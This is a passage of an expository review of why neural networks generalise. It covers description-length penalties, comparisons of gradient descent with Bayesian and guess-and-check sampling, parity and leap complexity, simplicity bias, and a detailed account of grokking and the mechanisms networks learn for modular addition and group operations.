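*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) designs a penalty that measures description length more directly than the usual weight norm does. It considers codes that first describe a transformer's weights and then the labels of the data, given the inputs and the network. It proves that some of these codes are asymptotically optimal, meaning that as the transformer's allowed depth and memory increase, the shortest total description approaches the best that any such code could achieve, up to a constant that does not depend on the data.

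The proof uses a transformer that works as an interpreter. Extra entries in front of the input hold a program, and the other weights simulate a universal computer that runs it. The code uses L bits for a program of L bits. Like Musat's theorem, this result concerns the best solution, and Shaw and colleagues note that no algorithm can find the exact minimum when time and memory are unlimited.

Their analysis also shows that the network's description length depends on whether the layers share weights. With shared weights and a suitable code, it is close to the length of the program. Without sharing, their bound on the description length grows with the allowed running time, because the code has to describe each layer separately even if all the layers do the same thing. An ordinary deep transformer can contain an unrolled loop, but a code that treats its layers separately does not use the repetition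 to shorten the description.

Shaw and colleagues then built a penalty that gradient descent can minimise. It treats weights as having a shorter description when they cluster around a few shared values. They tested it by training transformers to compute parity and then giving them longer sequences than those in the training data. For comparison, they used a compiler to set one network's weights to a known short solution before training.

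| Starting weights | Training objective | Cost of the weights | Training accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit to the data only | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | With the new penalty | 2.8 million bits | 100% | 60.4% |
| Short solution | With the new penalty | 870 bits | 100% | 100% |

The new penalty strongly favours the short solution, which needs about 3,000 times fewer bits and also fits the training data better. But training from random starting weights never reached it, and training also failed to reach the short solution in a simpler network. One possible cause, according to Shaw and colleagues, is that the clusters of weight values merged into one, whereas the known solution has several narrow clusters.

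## What gradient descent finds and what it misses

The arguments so far concern random draws, Bayesian averages or the best solution anywhere in weight space. Gradient descent takes small steps from one random setting of the weights, so it may never reach a solution that fills a large volume or has a small norm. How much the earlier results explain depends on whether these steps usually lead to the same functions as random sampling.

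### Training one network a million times

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two directly. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to classify each digit as even or odd. They stopped training as soon as the network made no errors on those images, then recorded its answers on 100 test images. Each pattern of 100 answers counted as one function, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, or about 10³⁰. They repeated this a million times from new random weights and counted how often each function appeared.

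They also needed to know how likely random weights that fit the training data were to produce each function. Nobody could find such weights for 10,000 images by chance, so they used a formula for infinitely wide networks to draw a million samples.

The average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the runs and 90% of the samples, and how often each of these functions appeared usually differed between the two methods by less than a factor of ten. The results were similar for pictures of clothing, film reviews and a small set of ionosphere measurements, and for several variants of gradient descent.

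This agreement is less surprising than 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so one can estimate a function's frequency by multiplying the error rates of individual images. The agreement therefore mostly means that both methods tend to misclassify the same images. This is evidence that they have similar biases, but other accurate classifiers might also tend to misclassify the same digits.

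### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested random sampling itself in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), using a method they called guess and check. It draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and repeats this until the network classifies every training example correctly. The number of draws needed rises so fast with the number of examples that they could use only 2 to 32 training images, from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with over 10,000 weights. It could fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images.

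The random networks generalised about as well as trained networks with a similar loss, after an adjustment for the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues explain this with the volume hypothesis, which holds that good solutions fill much more of weight space than bad ones that also fit the data. But they acknowledge that gradient descent does much better when the losses aren't matched, because guess and check mostly finds solutions with higher losses.

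In experiments with more data, networks trained without gradients, either by changing one weight at a time or by searching at random near the best setting so far, generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. This suggests that gradients aren't essential, but both methods are still local searches, so the result doesn't show that local search behaves like random sampling.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights, between −1 and 1, were unusually large. The loss therefore became tiny as soon as the network classified the training images correctly, and gradient descent almost stopped. With these weights and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, average test accuracy was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard, smaller starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Guess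 and check did not improve, because the scale of the weights has little effect on random ReLU networks.

Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that guess and check had found. Gradient descent improved the test accuracy of almost all of them, even though they already fitted the training data. Making the networks wider helped gradient descent but not guess and check. Making them deeper hurt guess and check, and either hurt gradient descent or did not affect it.

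So gradient descent has a useful bias of its own when data are scarce. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* tested whether this advantage lasts as the training set grows, using 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. Its networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1. The researchers estimated how many weight settings had each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that avoids combinations it has already visited often. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank with more training images. Mingard and colleagues' close match at 10,000 images fits this trend, although their Bayesian figures come from an approximation.

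In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) suggest why more data might help both methods. They trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, then estimated each network's volume by measuring how far its weights could move before the loss on the 1% sample became large. All three networks fitted that sample, but the one trained on it alone had by far the largest volume and the worst test accuracy, so a large volume does not guarantee good generalisation. With more data, nearly all solutions shrink in volume, but those that generalise poorly shrink faster.

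Theoretical results are also mixed. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem to continuous weights and to data with some wrong labels. Their result implies that good generalisation needs no special bias in gradient descent if a much smaller network explains the data and there are enough examples. But *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, guess and check gets worse with width and falls behind gradient descent. Guess and check improves with depth in this model, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found for small image classifiers.

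### Short programs that no fast learner can find

These comparisons mostly use tasks that gradient descent learns easily. Cryptography provides tasks that gradient descent almost certainly cannot learn, even though short programs solve them. A pseudorandom function has a short secret key, and without the key no fast algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin flips. For example, we could encrypt each input with the standard cipher AES and a fixed 128-bit key, and use the first bit of the result as the label. The code and the key together take perhaps 10,000 bits.

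A learner with unlimited computing time would need very few examples. Each label rules out about half of the wrong keys, so after 200 examples almost certainly only the correct key remains. Solomonoff's predictor would lose at most about 10,000 bits in total on such labels, however many it predicted.

Suppose a quickly trained network could correctly predict 60% of new labels. Then anyone could detect the cipher by training a network on some of its outputs and testing it on 1,000 others, and cryptographers would consider the cipher broken. With real coin flips, the accuracy would almost certainly be within five percentage points of 50%, so 60% would show that the labels weren't coin flips. So if secure pseudorandom functions exist, no fast training method can learn them, even though networks of moderate size can compute them.

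This limit applies to every fast learner, including people, not just to gradient descent. It means that no practical method can approximate Solomonoff induction on all short programs, so any explanation of deep learning in these terms has to specify which short programs training can find.

### Finding the relevant bits of a parity

Parity is a better test of gradient descent because there is a fast way to learn it. Suppose each input has 51 random bits and the label is the parity of k of them. The learner has to find those k bits. Each example gives a linear equation, so Gaussian elimination finds them from slightly more than 51 examples if all the labels are correct.

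Parity is harder for gradient descent to learn because finding only some of the relevant bits barely improves its predictions. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, the parity is the product of the relevant bits. A product that leaves out just one of them matches the correct label on exactly half of all inputs, which is no better than guessing.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that many kinds of network learn parities that depend on only k of the input bits. The error stays at chance level for a long time and then drops suddenly. The number of steps needed grows like the number of input bits raised to a power proportional to k. The gradient is slightly larger for the weights of the relevant bits, so these weights grow steadily before the error improves, which means that gradient descent is not just searching at random.

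We can calculate this signal for one ReLU unit whose starting weights are all +1 or −1, in a network whose output starts near zero. For k = 4, the average gradient is about 0.0011 for a relevant bit and 0.00007 for an irrelevant one, in units where a single example contributes −1, 0 or 1. It takes about 380,000 examples to reduce the random error of the average to the size of the signal.

| Relevant bits | Possible rules | Bits needed to name the rule | Examples until the noise is as small as the signal |
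|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,275 | 10.3 | 160 |
| 4 | 249,900 | 17.9 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 18,009,460 | 24.1 | 93 million |

Increasing the number of relevant bits, k, from two to six adds only 14 bits to the description but multiplies the number of examples needed by almost 600,000. Many small steps can extract the signal as well as one large batch can, but the number of examples needed still grows rapidly with k.

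A random sampler would need much less data. Because seven hidden units are enough to compute the parity of six bits, Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem guarantees the sampler 90% accuracy with about 76,000 examples, for a network with 1,000 hidden units and 8-bit weights. In a sample of that size, the noise in the unit's starting gradient is about 35 times the signal. But the sampler would take too long to run, since by the same calculation it could need about 2¹⁰⁹⁰⁰ draws.

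These figures also depend on how the inputs are distributed. If each bit is +1 three quarters of the time, every relevant bit has a correlation of about 0.11 with the parity of four bits, and around a hundred examples are enough to detect it. The rule is the same length as before, but gradient descent can now start easily by using these correlations.

### Leap complexity

The label can also give gradient descent a place to start. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, write a function as a sum of products of its inputs. They order the products to make the largest number of new inputs that any one product introduces as small as possible, and call that number the leap. They conjecture that when a function depends on only a few of d independent inputs, training time grows roughly like d² if the leap is 1 or 2, and like d to the power of the leap if it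 is larger.

| Function of 100 inputs | Leap | Training time, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 100,000,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 10,000 |

In the last function, x₁ correlates with the output by itself, so the network learns it first. Once some units respond to x₁, the product x₁x₂ produces a clear gradient for x₂, and the remaining inputs follow in the same way. In the first function, the network has to learn all four inputs together from a very weak signal.

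The last function contains the first as one of its terms and takes more symbols to write down, yet by this estimate gradient descent learns it 10,000 times faster. What the network has already learned determines what it can learn next, and program length does not capture this. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for some functions of normally distributed inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified training procedure. The estimates do not apply directly to photographs, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

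### The 2024 dialogue on Solomonoff induction

*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* (December 2024) is a discussion between Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel and Dmitry about how much local search matters. Lucius, whose bound for Bayesian networks came later, had argued in a talk that simple functions fill more of weight space, so fitting a network by gradient descent roughly approximates Solomonoff induction. Dmitry objected that a solution also needs a "learning story", a series of improvements that leads to it from an ordinary starting point. He thought the solution the Bayesian prior most favours is not learnable in any interesting real task. Lucius agreed that what gradient descent can find matters a great deal, and described his talk as a deliberately oversimplified first version.

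Kaarel compared gradient descent to evolution, which struggles to invent the wheel although the idea is simple. People find many concepts by thinking about what they need, rather than by gradually improving a bad concept. Lucius replied that a learner can make only small changes at each step and still end up far from where it started, because what it has learned affects which problems it works on next. That is a reasonable answer for a learner that chooses its own problems, but a network in ordinary training works on a fixed set of examples it didn't choose.

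In a comment, Kaarel also doubted that Bayesian networks generalise well at all. According to his rough calculations with Dmitry, infinitely wide networks that learn functions of bits behave more like a method for fitting polynomials than like a search for small circuits, possibly because they do not learn intermediate steps. He warned that the calculations might be wrong. If they are right, Mingard and colleagues' formula leaves out something that matters on harder tasks, though it works well for recognising digits.

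The discussion also cites *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel and colleagues, 2020), which tested finite networks on CIFAR-10 and film reviews. Bayesian averages predicted worse than networks from ordinary training, but they improved when the researchers gave the data more influence than Bayes' rule allows. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) used a sampler that needed far more computation and found that Bayesian networks did better than ordinary training on standard test data. It attributed most of the earlier effect to the use of altered copies of the training images. But its Bayesian networks did surprisingly badly when the test data differed from the training data. It seems too strong to say that Bayesian networks generally do worse than trained ones, but the two are not interchangeable.

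### Simple features come first

On ordinary data, networks often do learn in an order that resembles a preference for simplicity. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit et al., 2017) trained networks on images, some of them randomly labelled. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images peaked before the networks had fitted all the training labels, then fell as they memorised the random ones. One plausible reason is that examples that share a pattern push the weights in the same direction, while a random label pushes them in a direction that helps with only one image.

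The same tendency can do harm. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined pictures of the digits 0 and 1 to pictures of cars and trucks, so that either half determined the label. The trained networks used only the digit. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, accuracy fell to about chance, although the vehicles still determined the label.

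In other experiments, Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. Networks kept relying on the simplest feature even when a more complex one predicted the labels better. This lowered their accuracy on new data from the training distribution as well as on out-of-distribution data. Combining several networks did not reliably solve the problem because they tended to rely on the same feature.

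### Choosing features as data grow

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use minimum description length to predict when a network will switch features. A rule p costs L(p) bits to describe and wastes an average of D(p) bits per label, compared with the best possible prediction. For N examples, the learner should choose the rule that minimises

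L(p) + N × D(p).

Suppose a rule based on colour takes 200 bits to describe and wastes 0.30 bits per label, while one based on shape takes 3,200 bits and wastes 0.05. The shape rule takes 3,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.25 bits per label, so it gives the shorter total description after 12,000 labels.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify coloured digits as smaller or larger than 5. The training images came from several sources. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and in some experiments a small watermark revealed the source. As the training set grew, networks switched from using colour to using shape. In the watermark experiments, they later switched from shape to the watermark, which was more accurate on the training sources but could fail on new ones. More data can therefore make out-of-distribution predictions better or worse. The predicted and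 observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, though real networks switched gradually.

The account also explains the networks that ignored the vehicles. If the digit predicts every label, no extra bits are needed to correct errors, so a more complex rule can't give a shorter description, however much data there is. If the simpler feature is less accurate than the complex one, the theory predicts that the network will switch to the complex one given enough data. Shah and colleagues' networks may have had too little data to switch, or gradient descent may have failed to find the better rule.

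But the description lengths in this experiment come from neural networks. To estimate L(p), Marty and colleagues trained networks on growing samples in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples until the network had learned the feature, so a feature has a short description if the network learns it quickly. The high correlation shows that how quickly a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it relies on when they compete, but not that this feature has the shorter program. If a network needed ten million examples before it could beat chance on the parity of six bits, the same method would give that rule a description length of about ten million bits, although 24 bits are enough to specify it.

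## A case read in full: networks that learn modular addition

The experiments on competing features infer which features a network tends to use from its answers. For modular addition, researchers have worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. Modular addition is arithmetic on a circle, where the count returns to 0 when it reaches the modulus. On a clock, which has modulus 12, 10 + 3 gives 1. With modulus 113, 50 + 80 gives 17. In some experiments, a network first memorises its training answers and later learns a rule.

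### Generalisation long after memorisation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables such as an addition table. Each number is a separate symbol to the network, so nothing in the input shows that 6 follows 5. In their best-known example, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half hardly improved for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

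The delay depends on the amount of data. On a related task, when networks trained on a quarter to a third of the table, removing 1% of the data made generalisation take 40–50% longer. On some operations, the networks never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied addition modulo 113 and trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs, or about 3,830. Summaries often confuse this experiment with that of Power and colleagues. For example, *Deep learning as program synthesis* attributes the modulus of 113 and the 30% training share to Power and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues also used weight decay, while Power and colleagues' best-known run did not, and this difference matters for explaining the delay.

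The main network in Nanda and colleagues' study was a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights. It memorised the training pairs in about 1,400 passes through the data and generalised after about 10,000.

### Adding by rotation

The trained network places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × ka/113. The main network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, each step of 1 turns the angle by 44.6°, so 50 sits at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1° once full turns are removed. The network represents these angles by their cosines and sines, which are 0.341 and 0.940 for 50, and 0.849 and −0.528 for 80.

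It then adds the angles by multiplying these values, as in the standard trigonometric identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 = 0.79

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.940 × 0.849 − 0.341 × 0.528 = 0.62

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is where 17 sits on this circle. Finally, the network gives each possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer gets 1. But eight steps of 44.6° almost complete a full turn, so 9 and 25 get 0.998 on this circle. The network separates them from 17 by adding up the scores from all five circles:

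| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

If the five circles count equally, no wrong answer scores higher than 2.59. The actual network gives them somewhat different weights.

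### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing or deleting parts of the network. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with this sum lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. In the middle layer, 433 of the 512 units closely follow formulas that multiply waves of a single frequency, and replacing those units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

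Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines from the middle layer's output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess. Networks trained from four other sets of random weights worked the same way but used different frequencies, three or four each. The network did better with only the parts the formula describes, which is strong evidence that the formula captures what produces the right answers.

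Knowing the five frequencies, the researchers could go back and look for them in earlier versions of the network. They used two measures. The restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the scores, and so shows how well the rule works by itself. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and tests the network on its training pairs, which shows how much it still relies on memorised answers. Training had three phases:

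- Up to about 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Training loss and excluded loss both fell, and the key frequencies did nothing useful.
- From 1,400 to 9,400 passes, the rule formed. The restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, although test loss hardly changed.
- From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, the network lost its memorised answers, and test loss fell suddenly.

The sudden improvement therefore came well after the network had begun to build the rule. Until that improvement, the memorised part of the network was still adding wrong scores on new pairs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the mechanisms inside networks, describes grokking as the most complete demonstration of such measures. But it points out that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism, so they are little help in predicting a change.

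### How long is the learned rule?

A full addition table for modulus 113 has 12,769 answers. Each takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. To fit the training set, a network needs to store only the 3,830 answers in it, which take about 26,000 bits.

We can roughly estimate the length of the rule as the network stores it. Each of the 113 numbers needs a cosine and a sine on five circles, once as an input and once as a possible answer. That makes 2,260 values, or about 9,000 bits at 4 bits each. If each of the 512 units in the middle layer needs another 10 bits for its frequency, position and size, the total is about 14,000 bits.

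| Description | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| All the network's weights, at 32 bits each | 7,300,000 bits |
| The full table of answers | 87,000 bits |
| The answers in the training set | 26,000 bits |
| The learned rule, as the network stores it | 14,000 bits |
| The program text (a+b)%113 | 72 bits |

By this estimate, the rule is about half as long as the list of training answers but some 200 times as long as the program. It is longer than the program partly because the program receives numbers, while the network receives 113 unrelated symbols and has to learn their order, which takes about 610 bits to specify.

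Most of the difference comes from how the network stores the rule. A program could calculate all 113 positions on a circle from one frequency, but the network has separate weights for each number. The network also needs several circles. One would be enough with exact arithmetic, but the correct answer would then score less than 0.002 above the next-highest answers. The programming language has addition and remainders built in, while the network has to build multiplication out of attention and ReLU units. Training produced a description that is shorter than the list of answers but much longer than the shortest program.

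### Why training switches to the rule

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the switch to competition between two circuits, parts of the network that compute the answers in different ways. One stores the training answers and the other computes the rule. Training continues after every answer is right because raising the right answer's score still lowers the loss. Higher scores need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore comes to favour the more efficient circuit, the one that produces a given score with a smaller weight norm.

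The memorising circuit needs more weight for each additional training example, but the circuit that implements the rule needs the same amount however many examples there are. The rule is therefore more efficient above some critical number of examples. Grokking also requires that the network learn the rule more slowly than it memorises. In a simplified simulation that used two lookup tables in place of the circuits, generalisation was delayed only when the generalising table was both more efficient and slower to learn.

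Varma and colleagues measured the efficiency of each circuit separately, again using addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that the rule produced almost all the scores. As predicted, memorising took more weight as the training set grew, while the weight needed for the rule did not increase. Results for the same number of examples varied a lot, possibly because some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others.

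The theory also led them to look for two effects that nobody had reported:

- **Ungrokking.** They trained a network on the full table until it had learned the rule, then continued on a small part of the same table. Below a critical size, test accuracy fell from near 100% to near zero. This size did not depend on the strength of weight decay.
- **Semi-grokking.** If the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network might end up with a mixture. At least 6 of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs showed delayed generalisation to a middling accuracy, which was 83% in one case.

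Ungrokking is the more striking result, because the network already had a rule that fitted all the remaining examples. The rule had only become less efficient than storing the few answers that were left, which is the same trade-off as in minimum description length.

Varma and colleagues estimated the critical size at somewhat below 1,500 pairs, whose answers take about 10,000 bits to store. That is not far from the 14,000 bits estimated above for the rule. But the agreement could easily be a coincidence, because the estimate for the rule is rough and a weight norm is not a number of bits. Musat's theorem connects weight norms to bits only for looped networks, and these networks have no loops.

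Other moduli mostly fit this account. With modulus 401, 30% of the table is about 48,000 pairs, and Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised without delay. With modulus 53, 30% is about 840 pairs. The networks never generalised at the usual weight decay, but they did at five times that strength. If the critical size does not depend on weight decay, stronger decay should only speed up the change, so perhaps the networks with the usual decay needed more time.

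### The rise and fall of complexity

Branton DeMoss and colleagues measured description length during training in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. Compressing the file of weights directly shows very little, because most of it is random noise left over from the starting weights and from training. They therefore first rounded the weights and replaced the weight matrices with simpler approximations, keeping the change in loss below a set amount. They then compressed the result with bzip2, a standard program. The size of the compressed file is an upper limit on the complexity of the simplified network. These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by compressing the weights directly.

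The networks learned arithmetic modulo 113, training on 20% of the table for addition and multiplication and 30% for subtraction and division. Complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without any regularisation (a penalty or noise that limits complexity) stayed complex and never generalised.

This pattern is expected if generalisation comes from finding a shorter description. However, the networks in the main result were trained with weight decay, noise added to their weights, and a penalty that favoured simpler weight matrices. The compression method exploits the same kind of simplicity, so the experiment's design accounts for part of the fall in complexity. With weight decay alone, a cruder method based only on rounding did not show the rise and fall for addition or subtraction. DeMoss and colleagues argue that the change in complexity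 drives grokking, but the measurements are equally consistent with complexity falling because the network discards its memorised answers.

The compressed networks were also still too complex to guarantee good generalisation. With 2,554 training examples, the formula used in the paper gives an informative guarantee only if a network's description is shorter than about 5,000 bits, and none of the descriptions was that short.

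### What happens without weight decay

Furman points out that the memorised answers and the trigonometric rule fit the training data equally well, so something else must have led the network to the rule. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, an obvious candidate is the weight decay that the researchers added. When they removed it, the network never generalised, and the excluded loss showed no sign that the rule was forming.

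Networks also generalised with dropout, which switches off random units during training, at two of the three strengths tested. They never generalised with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, though Nanda and colleagues tried only three strengths of it. In Musat's theorem, the choice between these two penalties makes no difference in the limit of long programs, but here it may have determined whether the network learned the rule. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the rule has to be computed by many units together, while a penalty on absolute values favours using few.

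Weight decay is not strictly necessary, however, since Power and colleagues' best-known network generalised without it. On another task, they found that adding weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other methods, and that some random noise in training also helped. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete because it does not cover grokking without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly, which would explain why grokking then takes so long. That is plausible, but their experiments do not test it. In these results, the evidence that a penalty on weights can favour a compact rule is therefore stronger than the evidence that ordinary training does so by itself.

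Delayed generalisation alone does not show that a network has found an algorithm. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay to a mismatch between the weight norms that fit the training data and those that generalise. Using this idea, they produced the delay on image, language and molecule tasks and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression, where there are no competing circuits. The evidence that networks learn a rule for modular addition comes from examining their weights, and the delay only makes the change easier to observe.

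### The Clock and the Pizza

Some networks add numbers differently from the way Nanda and colleagues described. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and named the method of adding angles the Clock. When they replaced the transformer's attention with constant values, the network used a different method, the Pizza. It also places the numbers on circles, but then finds the point halfway between the two inputs.

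A clock face shows why this works. Seen from the centre, the halfway point between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the one between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and every other pair with this sum also has its halfway point on the line through 2 and 8. Each sum has its own line, so a network can determine the sum from the line the halfway point is on. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, because their halfway point is the centre, which lies on every line.

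The Pizza therefore gives weaker scores to pairs that are further apart on the circle. A formula with this property explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Using several circles makes up for the weaker scores. The network got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

Zhong and colleagues moved networks from one method to the other by varying the mix of constant and learned attention. The switch was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed more learned attention before they used the Clock. Both kinds of network reached 100% accuracy on the test pairs, so networks can learn the same function through different mechanisms.

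Many networks did not fit either description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy met Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion for circles, and the share was about 6–12% among networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the question of how these networks do the addition for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and cites Zhong and colleagues' paper among others. The percentages above suggest that this claim is too strong for networks in general, though it may be true of the networks that researchers usually choose to analyse.

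### One algorithm or several

Two papers from 2025 argue that the differences are smaller than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares all these methods to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in every group. The paper calls this an approximate version of the theorem, because it works even for prime moduli such as 113, which have no smaller factors to use.

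They found this pattern in networks with and without attention, with one to four layers. They also proved that, for modulus n, a number of frequencies proportional to log n is enough to separate the right answer clearly, and trained networks with learned positions used about that many. The number of bits needed to store the positions therefore grows roughly like n log n, compared with n² log n for the full table and log n for the text of the program. As n increases, the learned rule saves more space compared with the table, but the gap in size between the rule and the program also widens.

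Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and examined the inputs to all the middle-layer units that share a frequency. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc. Adding two positions on a circle, as the Pizza does, produces such a disc, whereas the Clock would produce only its edge.

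This is good evidence that the two networks start in the same way. It does not explain why the scores clearly depend on the distance between the inputs in only one of them, as Zhong and colleagues found. It also does not contradict most of what Nanda and colleagues established, because their strongest tests concern the final scores. Their formulas for the middle layer describe the units' outputs, while the 2025 papers describe the inputs to those units.

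The disagreement is partly about how much detail should count as part of the algorithm. McCracken and colleagues describe the networks at a level where the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. That description is shorter, but it leaves out details needed to rebuild the network. We therefore have to decide which details a network's program must specify before we can ask how long the program is.

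### Other groups

Modular addition is the simplest example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them, where every element can be undone. The 120 rearrangements of five objects also form a group, and combining two of them means doing one after the other.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes a disagreement over how networks learn this group. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda argued that networks represent each element by a matrix and combine elements by multiplying the matrices. This extends the rotation method, since a rotation is also a matrix. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it sorts the elements into classes called cosets. One coset contains the 24 rearrangements that move the first object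 to third place. If the second rearrangement then moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the first object ends up fifth.

Wu and colleagues found that the matrices rearrange a small set of points, a structure both groups had missed. For rearrangements of five objects, one such set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, which the matrices rearrange in the same way as the objects. Multiplying the matrices therefore also tracks where each object goes, which brings the two earlier explanations together.

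To test their explanation, they used it to write a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times faster than checking every pair of inputs. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The program could not guarantee 95% accuracy for the other 55% of networks, so the new explanation is still incomplete or does not apply to all of them.

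McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use cosets, or approximate versions of them, for every group. They based this on modular addition and rearrangements, and did not test the many groups in between. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) instead uses mathematical analysis to study networks that learn an arbitrary finite group. It argues that they learn the group's irreducible representations, the basic matrix representations that combine to form all its others. For modular addition, these correspond to the frequencies on the circle.

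## What has been found inside vision and language models

A network can learn modular addition by finding one short rule, but networks trained on photographs or ordinary text have far more to learn. They could learn a few compact algorithms, a great many narrow rules, or a mixture of both. Researchers usually study one part or one skill of such a network at a time.

### Circuits in an image classifier

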